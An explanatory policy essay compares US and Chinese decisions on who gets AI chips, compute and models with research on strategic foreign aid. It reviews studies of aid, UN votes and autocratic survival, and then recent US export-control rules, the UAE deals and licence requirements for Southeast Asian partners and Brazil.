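# AI Chips and Model Access as Rewards for Political Alignment: The Comparison with Strategic Foreign Aid

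## What Alesina and Dollar found about who receives foreign aid

The United States and China supply most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, and each can decide which other countries get the chips, data-centre capacity and models. Access tends to come more easily to governments that side with the supplier in diplomacy, defence and technology, which is known as political alignment. Foreign aid has long had a similar reputation for favouring the donor's allies. Economists have spent decades measuring how much aid goes to a donor's political friends and how much to the poor, and political scientists have asked whether such aid keeps friendly autocrats in power. Comparing AI access with aid means treating it as the same kind of reward and trying to apply what aid researchers learnt.

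In the statistics, foreign aid mostly means official development assistance, which consists of grants and of loans in which at least a quarter of the value amounts to a gift, according to Kamanga (2025) in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*. Strategic aid is aid that a government gives for its own foreign-policy ends, regardless of the recipient's need. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which operators install by the thousand in data centres. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences for US chips and has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade. The buyer still pays for the chip,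 so Washington gives only the permission. Few other states could act as donors, since *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the US and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, at about ninety per cent.

No published study seems to have applied the aid economists' tests to chips or models, though some writing on AI policy comes close to the comparison. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes model access as "an instrument of alignment diplomacy" and cites the United Arab Emirates, the subject of a US chip rule in July 2026. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the big Gulf deals with tying the region's digital infrastructure to American rather than Chinese technology. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes two successive US administrations for seeing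 advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* explains unequal access by structural power, meaning control over who can produce the technology. None of these works uses the statistics on aid, which are much less clear-cut than their reputation suggests.

### The regressions of 2000

Most later work on the politics of aid starts from Alesina and Dollar (2000), in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*. The two economists took the bilateral aid (aid from one government directly to another) that the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the donors' statistics, recorded from 1970 to 1994. They averaged it over five-year periods, which smooths out one-off grants, and then looked for the characteristics of recipients that went with larger sums. In outline the equation was

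ln(aid) = population + income + openness to trade + democracy + colonial past + UN voting similarity + period effects + error,

with a coefficient to estimate on each term. UN voting similarity was the share of votes in the UN General Assembly on which recipient and donor voted the same way. The Assembly gives every member state one vote and takes many votes a year, so almost every recipient has a long public record, and that is a large part of the measure's appeal.

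The equation models the logarithm of aid, so a rise of one standard deviation σ in a variable with coefficient b multiplies aid by e^(bσ). The standard deviation is a typical gap between countries, and using it puts unlike variables on a common scale. A country one standard deviation more open to trade than another received 20% more total aid. The same comparison gives 39% more for democracy, 87% more for a colonial past, and 172% more for voting with Japan.

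Politics has a more modest lead over need and policy than those four numbers suggest when the two are compared by how much of the variation in aid they explain. Population and the time period alone explain 17%. Adding measures of need and policy (income, democracy and openness) raises the figure to 30%. Adding the political variables (UN voting and colonial past) instead raises it to 35%.

The effect on particular countries could still be perverse, since a former colony that was not a democracy received about $25 per person, while a democracy that had never been a colony received about $14. But a colonial past is an unusual form of political alignment, because a government cannot acquire one by changing sides. The aid former colonies receive may also owe as much to language, habit and old administrative ties as to anything they now do for the donor.

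In the abstract of their published article, Alesina and Dollar wrote that political and strategic considerations dictated aid "as much" as recipients' needs and policies did. In the abstract of the 1998 working paper, they had written "much more than", which matches the popular summary that donors care far more about politics than about poverty. The published wording is the better one to quote because it fits the explained variance more closely.

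Voting with the United States did not predict total aid once the equation had separate terms for Egypt and Israel, two recipients unusual enough to distort averages. It did predict US aid, which was 78% higher for each standard deviation of voting similarity. Outside Egypt and Israel, US aid also favoured poor, democratic and open states. A donor can reward friends and respond to need at the same time, so a list of friendly recipients is poor evidence that need played no part.

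Countries that democratised received about 50% more aid, so a government's conduct could affect how much it received even though political ties strongly influenced aid. Foreign direct investment, the money that private companies put into businesses abroad, responded more to good economic policy and the protection of property rights. This difference suggests that colonial ties and UN votes were not merely hidden signs of a well-run economy, because private investors should then have favoured countries with them too.

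### Rewarding friends or buying votes

A correlation between aid and votes can be explained in two ways. Donors may reward governments that already agree with them, in which case the votes reflect existing agreement. Or donors may pay for votes they would not otherwise get, in which case the vote is a policy concession, something a recipient government does for a donor in return for a benefit.

Alesina and Dollar preferred the first reading, that votes are a marker of an alliance and the alliance is the reason for the aid. They also used instrumental variables, a technique that keeps only the part of voting behaviour that outside factors predict, so that payments for votes cannot produce the correlation on their own. The technique works only if those factors affect aid solely through voting. Most national traits that shape a country's diplomacy also affect its aid in other ways, so the technique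 could not settle which reading was right.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used a better test in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise force. Ten of its fifteen members are non-permanent. They serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately, so the date a country loses its seat does not depend on its relations with the US. Kuziemko and Werker compared the aid each developing country received while on the Council with the aid it received while off it, from 1946 to 2001. A seat raised US economic and military aid by 59%, or roughly $16 million a year on the sample's average of about $26 million (in 1996 dollars). Aid from UN agencies rose by 8%.

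The US average is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the UN average is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The variation between years is stronger evidence. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra US aid in the third of years with the fewest articles, but nearly 170% more in the third with the most, or about 110% more in a smaller sample that also accounts for national income. Governments start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so Angola and Cameroon could not have known they would be members when the United States sought votes for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

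The timing also fits this explanation. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the UN Security Council, rose in the election year, and fell back almost to its old level once the term ended. If the country's influence had been growing anyway, aid should have risen before the election, and if donors had simply become more aware of its poverty, aid should have stayed high after the term. Donors could also penalize countries by withdrawing aid, as when Yemen lost US aid after refusing to support the use of force against Iraq.

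This design records only who held a seat, not how they voted. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues used 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015, some of them from the archives in Geneva. They divided the temporary members into those that voted with the United States every time in a given year and those that broke with it at least once. The loyal members received about 42% more US aid than countries off the Council, while the others received no detectable increase. Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where the United States has the most votes, each rose by about 51% for the loyal members, although the difference between loyal and disloyal members is not statistically clear for the World Bank.

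When Dreher and colleagues held voting similarity in the General Assembly constant, loyal members still received about a third more US aid, so general friendship does not explain the premium. They concede that something unmeasured could drive both these members' votes and their aid, but they had already controlled for the obvious candidate, a country's overall closeness to the United States.

They also found that governments friendly to the United States received money openly, as bilateral aid, while politically distant governments received it through the IMF and the World Bank, where voters and opposition politicians find it harder to trace a favour back to the White House. Tanzania, which voted with the United States fairly often, saw its US aid rise from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the UN Security Council in 1975. Ecuador had an unfriendly president when it served in 1991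 and 1992. The United States cut its bilateral aid to Ecuador, but World Bank money rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990. Data limited to bilateral aid, such as the data Alesina and Dollar used, therefore misses part of what a donor pays to governments that are not its friends.

Vote buying is less clear in the General Assembly, although a US law in force from 1983 to 1990 restricted aid to countries that consistently opposed American positions at the UN. Kamanga studied 93 developing countries with voting and delegation records from 2000 to 2016, and counted aid commitments from all the main Western donors together. Countries that voted with the United States more often overall could expect more aid the following year, but agreement on the votes that the State Department lists as important brought little or no extra aid. A donor buying votes would pay most for the ones it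 cared about, as the United States appears to do in the Security Council. The Assembly pattern looks more like a reward for general political alignment, which is close to what Alesina and Dollar had supposed.

Benefits can also create friends. Meyer and Wesseler (2025), in *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks*, modelled two rival powers bidding for third countries and estimated the effects from Cold War data. They found that payments and threats shifted countries' political alignment, at considerable expense. Causation therefore runs both ways, and a correlation between aid and friendship does not show how much each direction contributes.

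### What UN votes measure

Much of this evidence uses General Assembly votes to measure political alignment, and that measure has faults that bear directly on the most striking number in the 2000 article. Häge and Hug (2016) raised two of them in *Consensus voting and similarity measures in international organisations*. Countries will agree on some votes by chance, and the usual measures ignore the many resolutions that the Assembly adopts by consensus, without a recorded vote. Suppose two governments take opposite sides on four resolutions out of ten and agree on the other six. Their rate of disagreement is 40%. If two of the six were adopted by consensus and are left out of the data, the measured rate rises to 50%, and if four were, it rises to 67%, even though neither government has changed its position.

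Researchers have several measures of how similarly two countries vote. The common index S is 1 − 2D, where D is the observed rate of disagreement and an abstention counts as half a disagreement with a yes or a no. Cohen's κ is 1 − D/E, where E is the disagreement that two countries with the same voting habits would produce by chance. Häge and Hug tried each index in the equation for total aid, with and without consensus decisions, which gave four versions. Democracy, openness and colonial past kept their effects in all four, but voting with Japan, the variable behind the 172%, lost statistical significance in every one. Häge and Hug call the effects of voting similarity "far from robust".

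The Japan effect may be weaker still. Häge and Hug write that they could reproduce it with the original measure, but the coefficient in their table is 0.021, compared with 0.153 in the published article, and is not significant. The largest political effect in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* is therefore the least reliable.

The finding on aid from the United States alone holds up better. Häge and Hug also found that voting with the United States had a positive effect when they used the original measure, and again with κ once they counted consensus decisions, but not with S. Alesina and Dollar's published table shows richer countries receiving more US aid, which contradicts the finding that US aid favoured poorer countries. When Häge and Hug re-estimated the model from the same data, the coefficient on income was negative, so the printed sign is probably an error.

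Another fault is that a falling rate of agreement does not show which country moved. Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S*, by the keeper of a widely used database of UN voting positions, points out that in recent years it was mostly the United States. A recipient can therefore look less aligned without having changed any of its votes. To address this, the database estimates a separate position, or ideal point, for each country in each year.

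Ideal points still describe how countries vote on the Assembly's agenda, which may have little to do with how well any two of them get on. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2026), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, measured relations from events instead. They had a large language model search for the major political dealings between every pair of UN members from 1950 to 2024 and score each of the 833,485 events from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). Each pair's yearly score is a running average in which older events gradually lose weight. After the 1960s, the correlation between distance on this measure and distance in UN voting averaged just 0.06. India and Pakistan vote alike in the Assembly, as do Greece and Türkiye, though neither pair is friendly.

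That number doesn't rule out UN voting as a measure for studying aid, because it covers all pairs of countries and most pairs include no major donor. The pairs that matter for aid are those between a donor and its recipients. Fan and colleagues compared the two measures for the United States and China and found that they move together to a degree, though UN voting barely reflects the deterioration in relations after 2018. Their results are a bigger problem for any scheme that sorts the world into camps. When they tried to predict how two countries get on from each one's relations with four major powers, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.30.

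Using event data to study rewards would also be partly circular. The scoring scheme counts giving aid as a cooperative act, so a regression of aid on the event score would partly regress aid on itself. A study of chips would have the same problem, since the addition of Chinese companies to the US export blacklist scores −7 among the US–China events of 2024. To test whether friendly countries get more chips, a researcher would first have to remove export decisions from the measure of friendship.

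## How aid buys concessions and whether it keeps autocrats in power

The extra aid given to loyal members of the Security Council suggests that some governments sell policy concessions, but it does not explain why some accept less aid for them than others. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2007), in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions*, modelled such deals by assuming that the leaders on both sides want above all to stay in office. In their model, the amount of aid needed to buy a concession depends more on how many people the recipient's ruler has to keep content than on how much the concession harms the country as a whole.

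### The price of a concession

The model belongs to selectorate theory, which explains leaders' actions by looking at the people they depend on. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a presidential democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is roughly half of those who vote. A military ruler's winning coalition may be a few hundred officers.

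Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash, contracts and official posts, which only supporters receive. They can also provide public goods, such as clean water and safe streets, which everyone enjoys. Private goods get more expensive as the coalition grows, because every new member needs a share, so leaders with large coalitions rely mainly on public goods.

Suppose that a donor's leader wants an air base abroad because it would please voters at home. In the recipient country the base is unpopular, and the ruler's own supporters dislike it as much as anyone. They may switch to a challenger if it leaves them worse off, so the ruler agrees only if the aid makes up their loss. When each of W coalition members loses the equivalent of c dollars, the lowest price the ruler can accept is

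P = c × W,

and a deal is possible if the concession is worth at least P to the donor's leader.

Suppose the concession costs each member of a ruler's coalition the equivalent of $100. A ruler with 1,000 backers can accept $100,000, while one with a million needs $100 million. A donor willing to pay up to $10 million can make a deal only with the first ruler, and the donor and that ruler then have a gain of $9.9 million to divide. The full model also accounts for government revenue. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor government, so concessions cost least in poor autocracies.

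The rest of the population may lose a great deal. If ten million people live in the country and the base costs each of them $100, the total loss is $1 billion, but the aid only has to compensate 1,000 of them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that such aid benefits the leaders of both countries and harms the recipient's citizens but not the donor's. The harm depends on the concession, though. A UN vote on a subject that nobody at home follows does the public almost no harm, and the donor may fund a clinic in return.

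Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, tested the model on bilateral aid from OECD countries between 1960 and 2001. Relatively poor states with small coalitions were the most likely to get aid. Among recipients, the amount rose with the size of the coalition, as it should if leaders with larger coalitions need more aid in exchange for concessions. This would reconcile the model, in which donors buy concessions mainly from autocrats, with Alesina and Dollar's finding that more democratic countries received more aid. But donors who simply liked democracies would also give them more, so the amounts alone cannot show that the aid was a payment for concessions.

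### What the money does for a ruler

In the illustration, a donor in a hurry might pay $5 million for a concession that the ruler could have sold for $100,000. The remaining $4.9 million is a rent, meaning income that a government receives without taxing its population. Divided among the 1,000 backers, it comes to $4,900 each, which gives them a good reason to keep the ruler in office.

Rents also reduce a government's need to tax. People who pay taxes can demand something in return, and a government that does not need their money has less reason to listen. Researchers first made this argument about oil and later extended it to aid, as Bermeo (2016) describes in *Aid is Not Oil*. The sums need not be large relative to the economy. In *The Amplification Effect*, Dutta, Leeson and Williamson (2013) recount the economist Peter Bauer's argument that aid is usually a small share of national income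 but a large share of what a government can spend as it chooses.

Aid for schools can end up funding the army if it is fungible, meaning that it replaces money the government would have spent on schools anyway. If a government plans to spend $50 million on schools and $50 million on its army, and a donor pays for the schools, the government can spend all $100 million on the army. The donor's accounts will still show that every dollar of aid went to education. *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid* provides evidence that autocracies are more likely than democracies to divert development aid to the military, which they need if they respond to aid by restricting civil liberties.

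Donors can limit this. Bermeo quotes Hilary Benn, a former British development secretary, as saying that Britain considered it too risky to give education money to Kenya's government and accounted for it through a separate bank account. Even when a separate account stops theft, a government can still cut its own school budget. Fungibility may be lowest under the worst rulers, because aid for schools frees up no money if the ruler never meant to build them.

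Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), is a standard example of a client ruler, one whose hold on power depends partly on a foreign patron. He received hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exchange for supporting the fight against communists in Angola's civil war. Bermeo suggests that donors would have preferred the money to do some good in Zaire, but kept paying for strategic reasons.

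### Whether aided autocrats last longer

Testing the claim is hard because donors do not hand out aid at random. *Coming into Money* (Licht 2010) found that donors are more likely to send aid to leaders who are in danger of losing power, so a simple comparison could show aided leaders falling more often than others even if the aid helped them. The studies also measure different outcomes. A ruler can fall while the dictatorship survives, and a dictatorship can become less repressive under the same ruler.

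Kono and Montinola (2009), in *Does Foreign Aid Support Autocrats, Democrats, or Both?*, studied 621 leaders in 123 countries from 1960 to 1999. They used survival analysis, which estimates how a leader's risk of losing office changes with circumstances. Current aid helped democratic leaders stay in office more than it helped autocrats, while aid accumulated over the years helped autocrats more. They suggest that autocrats can stockpile aid for a later crisis, and that an autocrat who already has a large stock gains less from the next payment. If they are right, a study of recent aid alone will underestimate how much an autocrat benefits from a long relationship with a patron.

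In a 2009 study, Kevin Morrison grouped aid with the revenue of state-owned oil companies and other non-tax government income, and concluded that all of it makes regimes more stable, including democracies. In one of his main tests, which covered 98 countries from 1973 to 2001, higher grants per person were associated with fewer three-point changes, in either direction, on the Polity scale, which rates countries from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic).

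Bermeo reran that test on Morrison's data and split it by period. The coefficient on grants was −0.066 before 1989 and −0.005 after 1991, when it was no longer statistically significant. Revenue from state enterprises had a significant effect only in the later period. The grant data were also poor. They included large grants to rich countries and left out aid in kind, and non-random gaps removed about two-thirds of the possible observations.

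Ahmed (2012), in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income*, combined aid with remittances, the money migrants send home, arguing that both let an autocrat spend more on patronage. Across 97 countries between 1975 and 2004, governments in more autocratic countries were less likely to lose office, and their regimes less likely to collapse, when the country received more of this combined income. But only one model in the main results table separated aid from remittances, and neither had a significant effect in it.

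Ahmed's scale of autocracy was also flawed, because moving from −10 to −9 on the Polity scale counted more than 200 times as much as moving from 9 to 10. Bermeo made the steps equal, used the values from the year before any change of government, and dropped a set of controls that had removed 29% of the observations. Aid then had no significant effect on the survival of autocratic governments in any period. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith wrote in a 2010 article that oil and aid both help leaders with small coalitions survive, but according to Bermeo, their table supports this only for oil (p = 0.87 for aid).

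Dutta and colleagues studied how democratic or autocratic a regime is instead of how long it lasts. Using five-year averages for 124 countries from 1960 to 2009, they concluded that aid makes democracies more democratic and dictatorships more dictatorial. The pattern held under several methods of addressing two-way causation, most of which used earlier values of the variables as instruments. It held even for aid meant to improve government and civil society.

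They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in aid, about nine percentage points of national income, moves the average dictatorship nearly half a standard deviation towards autocracy and the average democracy about one standard deviation towards democracy. The effects look smaller in Polity points, which have a standard deviation of 6.6 across the sample. The coefficients in their fullest model imply that a dictatorship's score falls by about 1.5 points and a democracy's rises by about one point.

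Part of that pattern may come from how the equation is set up. It classes a country as a democracy or a dictatorship by its Polity score in the same period, which is also the outcome variable, and it has no separate term for being a democracy. If a country receives a steady 10% of its income in aid and democratises for unrelated reasons, the variable for aid to democracies jumps from 0 to 10 just as the Polity score rises, so the regression can attribute the change to aid. Using earlier values as instruments may reduce the problem, but it does not supply the missing term.

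Of these studies, Kono and Montinola's gives the best reason to think that aid helps autocrats in particular, because it explains why the benefit should build up slowly. Morrison's result seems to come mostly from the Cold War years, and Ahmed's does not hold when aid is analyzed separately.

### The donor's purpose

Bermeo's explanation for the change after the Cold War starts from the same kind of deal as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's, but lets a democratic donor choose what kind of aid to give. Fungible aid F goes into the ruler's budget in effect, while non-fungible aid N pays for things the ruler would not have bought. The donor's payoff from a deal is

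ω + θ + S(R − F − N) − βF.

Here ω is the value of the concession, θ is an extra value that only strategically important states can offer, and S(R − F − N) is what the donor gets from spending what remains of its total resources, R, on other things. The last term, βF, is the harm the donor feels it does by making democracy less likely. The ruler prefers fungible aid, so a donor that insists on non-fungible aid has to give more.

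Bermeo supposes that a little more of the ruler's cooperation costs either three units of non-fungible aid or two of fungible aid. The donor counts each unit spent as 1 and adds β for each fungible unit, to reflect its concern for democracy abroad. The totals are 3 for non-fungible aid and 2 + 2β for fungible aid, so the donor picks non-fungible aid only when β is above one half. A donor that cares little about democracy abroad will choose fungible aid. When the Cold War ended, most concessions became less valuable and Western governments cared more about democracy, so the model predicts less fungible aid. States that remained strategically important should have kept more of it, because they needed large packages and each extra unit of non-fungible aid is worth less to a ruler than the one before.

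To test this, Bermeo studied 129 developing countries from 1973 to 2010 and counted a country as moving towards democracy when its Polity score rose by at least three points in a year. This happened in 4.7% of country-years up to 1990. In that period, doubling aid per person was associated with about 15% lower odds of such a move, which would reduce the yearly chance from 4.7% to about 4.0%. From 1993, the coefficient on aid was positive but not statistically significant, and the difference between the two periods was significant. The pattern held when Bermeo compared each country only with itself over time. The link between oil revenue, which often goes straight to the government, and democratization did not weaken in the same way.

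The exception was the five countries that received the most US military aid in a given year. Among these, doubling development aid after the Cold War was associated with more than 70% lower odds of democratic change. This estimate is uncertain because five countries a year from 1993 to 2010 make at most ninety observations, and at the average rate only about four of those would have included a move towards democracy. However, Bermeo found a similar pattern among the top ten recipients.

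None of this shows that aid produces democracy, and Bermeo does not argue that it does. Alesina and Dollar had already found that surges in aid seldom preceded democratisation. Bermeo also measured aid in a single year, two years before the outcome, so if Kono and Montinola are right that autocrats stockpile aid, some of its help to them would not appear in the results. Bermeo inferred the shift to less fungible aid from the contrast with oil and did not observe how governments spent the money.

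### Why a rival patron weakens conditions

Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, had found a similar break in sub-Saharan Africa. In data from 1975 to 1997, aid had a small positive effect on democracy there, but only after the Cold War. Dunning explained this by conditionality, the threat to withdraw a benefit if the recipient doesn't do what the donor asks. During the Cold War, Western governments could demand democratic reforms, but African rulers had little reason to believe that a donor competing with the Soviet Union would cut off an ally. The threat became more credible after the Soviet Union collapsed.

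A short calculation shows how much a rival matters. A ruler who expects reform to cost him R will agree to it only if

p × (A − B) > R,

where A is the aid at stake, B is what another patron would pay to replace it, and p is the chance that the donor carries out its threat. Suppose that the aid is worth $100 million a year and the ruler puts the cost of a fair election at $60 million. A certain threat with no rival in sight works, because 100 is more than 60. If a rival would provide $70 million, refusing costs only $30 million. If there is no replacement but the ruler sees only an even chance that the donor means it, the expected loss is $50 million, and he still refuses.

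When donors are rivals, a ruler who loses aid from one can turn to another. This makes each donor less willing to cut off aid, since it could lose an ally to its rival.

A second buyer also raises the price of concessions. In the earlier illustration, a lone donor could buy the concession from the ruler with 1,000 backers for as little as $100,000. If a rival values the same concession at $8 million, the donor must offer about that much to win, and nearly all of it is rent for the ruler. Meyer and Wesseler found that great powers changed other countries' alignment only at considerable expense, as one would expect from this kind of bidding.

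Dunning's explanation and Bermeo's both predict a break around 1990, so the timing doesn't show which is right. Nor do the results for the top recipients of military aid, because donors are likely both to give those governments money they can spend freely and to hesitate to cut them off. The donor can matter as much as the period. Bermeo's earlier work found that aid from oil-rich autocracies has entrenched dictatorships since the Cold War, while aid from democracies has not. China is an autocracy but not an oil-rich one, so this finding does not apply to it directly.

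How a ruler responds to aid also depends on what he expects to happen if he makes concessions. *How foreign aid can foster democratization in authoritarian regimes* (2009) covers 190 authoritarian regimes in 101 countries from 1960 to 2002. Aid helped the dictators with the smallest coalitions stay in power. Dictators who expected to remain in office after democratising were more likely to respond to aid by opening up, which makes sense because they have less to lose from reform.

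Strategic aid can therefore prolong autocratic rule. The risk is greatest when a ruler depends on the support of only a few people, can spend the money freely and knows that the patron will not withdraw it. Mobutu was in roughly that position for much of the Cold War. Most autocrats who have received aid from democracies since then have not been in that position, and there is little evidence that the aid kept them in power.

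## How the United States and China decide who gets chips, compute and models

Aid donors report what they give each country, but no comparable record exists for AI chips. The best evidence on who gets them is therefore the rules and officials' stated reasons for them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues most of the rules, and companies such as Nvidia choose among the customers the rules allow.

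### The tiers of 2025

The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House wrote of making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other states under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a national cap of about 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's.

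This was unusually explicit, since both the quantity and the way to raise it were published. But the tiers did not follow alliances closely. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier, as were Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before most of it was due to take effect. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, quotes BIS as saying that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. In the meantime, the administration negotiated with important buyers one at a time.

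### The United Arab Emirates

Before it got its chips, the UAE could offer the United States a break with Chinese suppliers. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, had used equipment from the Chinese technology group Huawei. Under American pressure, its chief executive said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. Although G42 is a company, the UAE's national security adviser chairs it, so its break with Huawei comes close to a policy concession.

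During President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Reuters reported that a preliminary version would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. G42's annual share alone would have been twice the cap that the tier rule had set for the whole country through 2027. In return, the UAE promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. Six months later, in November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, about a third of its proposed annual share.

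In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries, giving it easier access to chips and to some military and space equipment. BIS wrote in the Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the war against Iran. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's efforts to control the re-export of sensitive goods.

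The United States lets specific buyers in the UAE, rather than the whole country, receive chips without a licence. Emirati government agencies qualify, but state-owned companies do not count as agencies. Eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries also qualify because they are on an approved list. The only Emirati companies on the list are G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, and their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again. Every other firm in the UAE needs a licence or a place on the list. The Commerce Secretary decides who joins the list after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

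This decision looks more like a reward for political alignment than any other chip decision of the period, because BIS named both the UAE's help in the war and the benefit it received in the same document. The war cannot explain the original deal, however, since the framework came first. The break with Huawei and the promised investment are more likely explanations for that deal, while help in the war may have earned the later upgrade. BIS also had an ordinary regulatory reason, since it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to stop smuggling. But a government rewarding an ally would probably mention good export controls anyway, so we can't tell from the official reasons how much each one counted.

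Another possible explanation is the Trump family's business interests. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used USD1, a dollar-linked cryptocurrency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision corrupt. She also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of the company that issues USD1. She and other Senate Democrats asked for hearings.

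CNBC found nothing in the rule to show that these dealings influenced it. Officials do not seem to have replied directly to the accusation. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS credited the defence partnership and the UAE's support in the war, and did not mention MGX. If Warren is right, the UAE was paying a leader privately rather than giving the United States a policy concession. The aid studies mostly assume that donors' leaders want policy concessions, so they would miss such a payment.

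### Chips for a rival

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier for China to buy some advanced chips, which shows that the United States does not reserve them for friendly countries. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licence applications covering the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. It kept the presumption of refusal for more powerful chips.

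The conditions are meant to protect American buyers and keep the chips from forbidden users. The seller must show that the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.

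Washington also takes 25% of the revenue in exchange for allowing chip sales to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It appears to collect this share through a tariff introduced the same week. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the tariff adds 25% to certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to a foreign customer.

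None of the conditions requires China to change its foreign policy. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, defended the approvals by arguing that winning the AI race takes "the best innovation and the most diffusion" (Kyiv Post, *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*). This commercial strategy gives Washington a reason to sell widely, whatever the buyer's politics.

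Under the January rule, BIS would consider a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai, but it still presumed it would refuse one from the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Many Chinese companies did not need to own chips abroad anyway, because they could rent time on someone else's.

### Licences for partners

In November 2026 BIS restricted this kind of renting. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another state under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing speed. About 570 chips at the January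 rule's ceiling of 21,000 units each would reach that threshold, and a data centre of that size is small by current standards.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means passing controlled chips, or remote access to them, to a buyer the exporting government meant to exclude.

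All five have formal ties to the United States. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Washington designated Brazil a major non-NATO ally in 2019. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the Trump administration in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026 (Simanjuntak, *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*). India's Ministry of External Affairs also lists Indonesia among the members at the first meeting of Trump's Board of Peace. Singapore lets American forces use its air and naval bases, and was the only Southeast Asian founding signatory of Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains. Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, counted it among Washington's most trusted partners in AI.

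On the day BIS announced the rule, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that Singapore had signed another American-backed declaration, this one on preventing the unauthorised transfer of technology. Singapore's government answered that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other states' laws, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

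Diversion was a real concern. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) notes that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. The timing suggests that domestic politics also played a part. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Commerce Department rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, just as Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. The department also seemed keen to share responsibility, as BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

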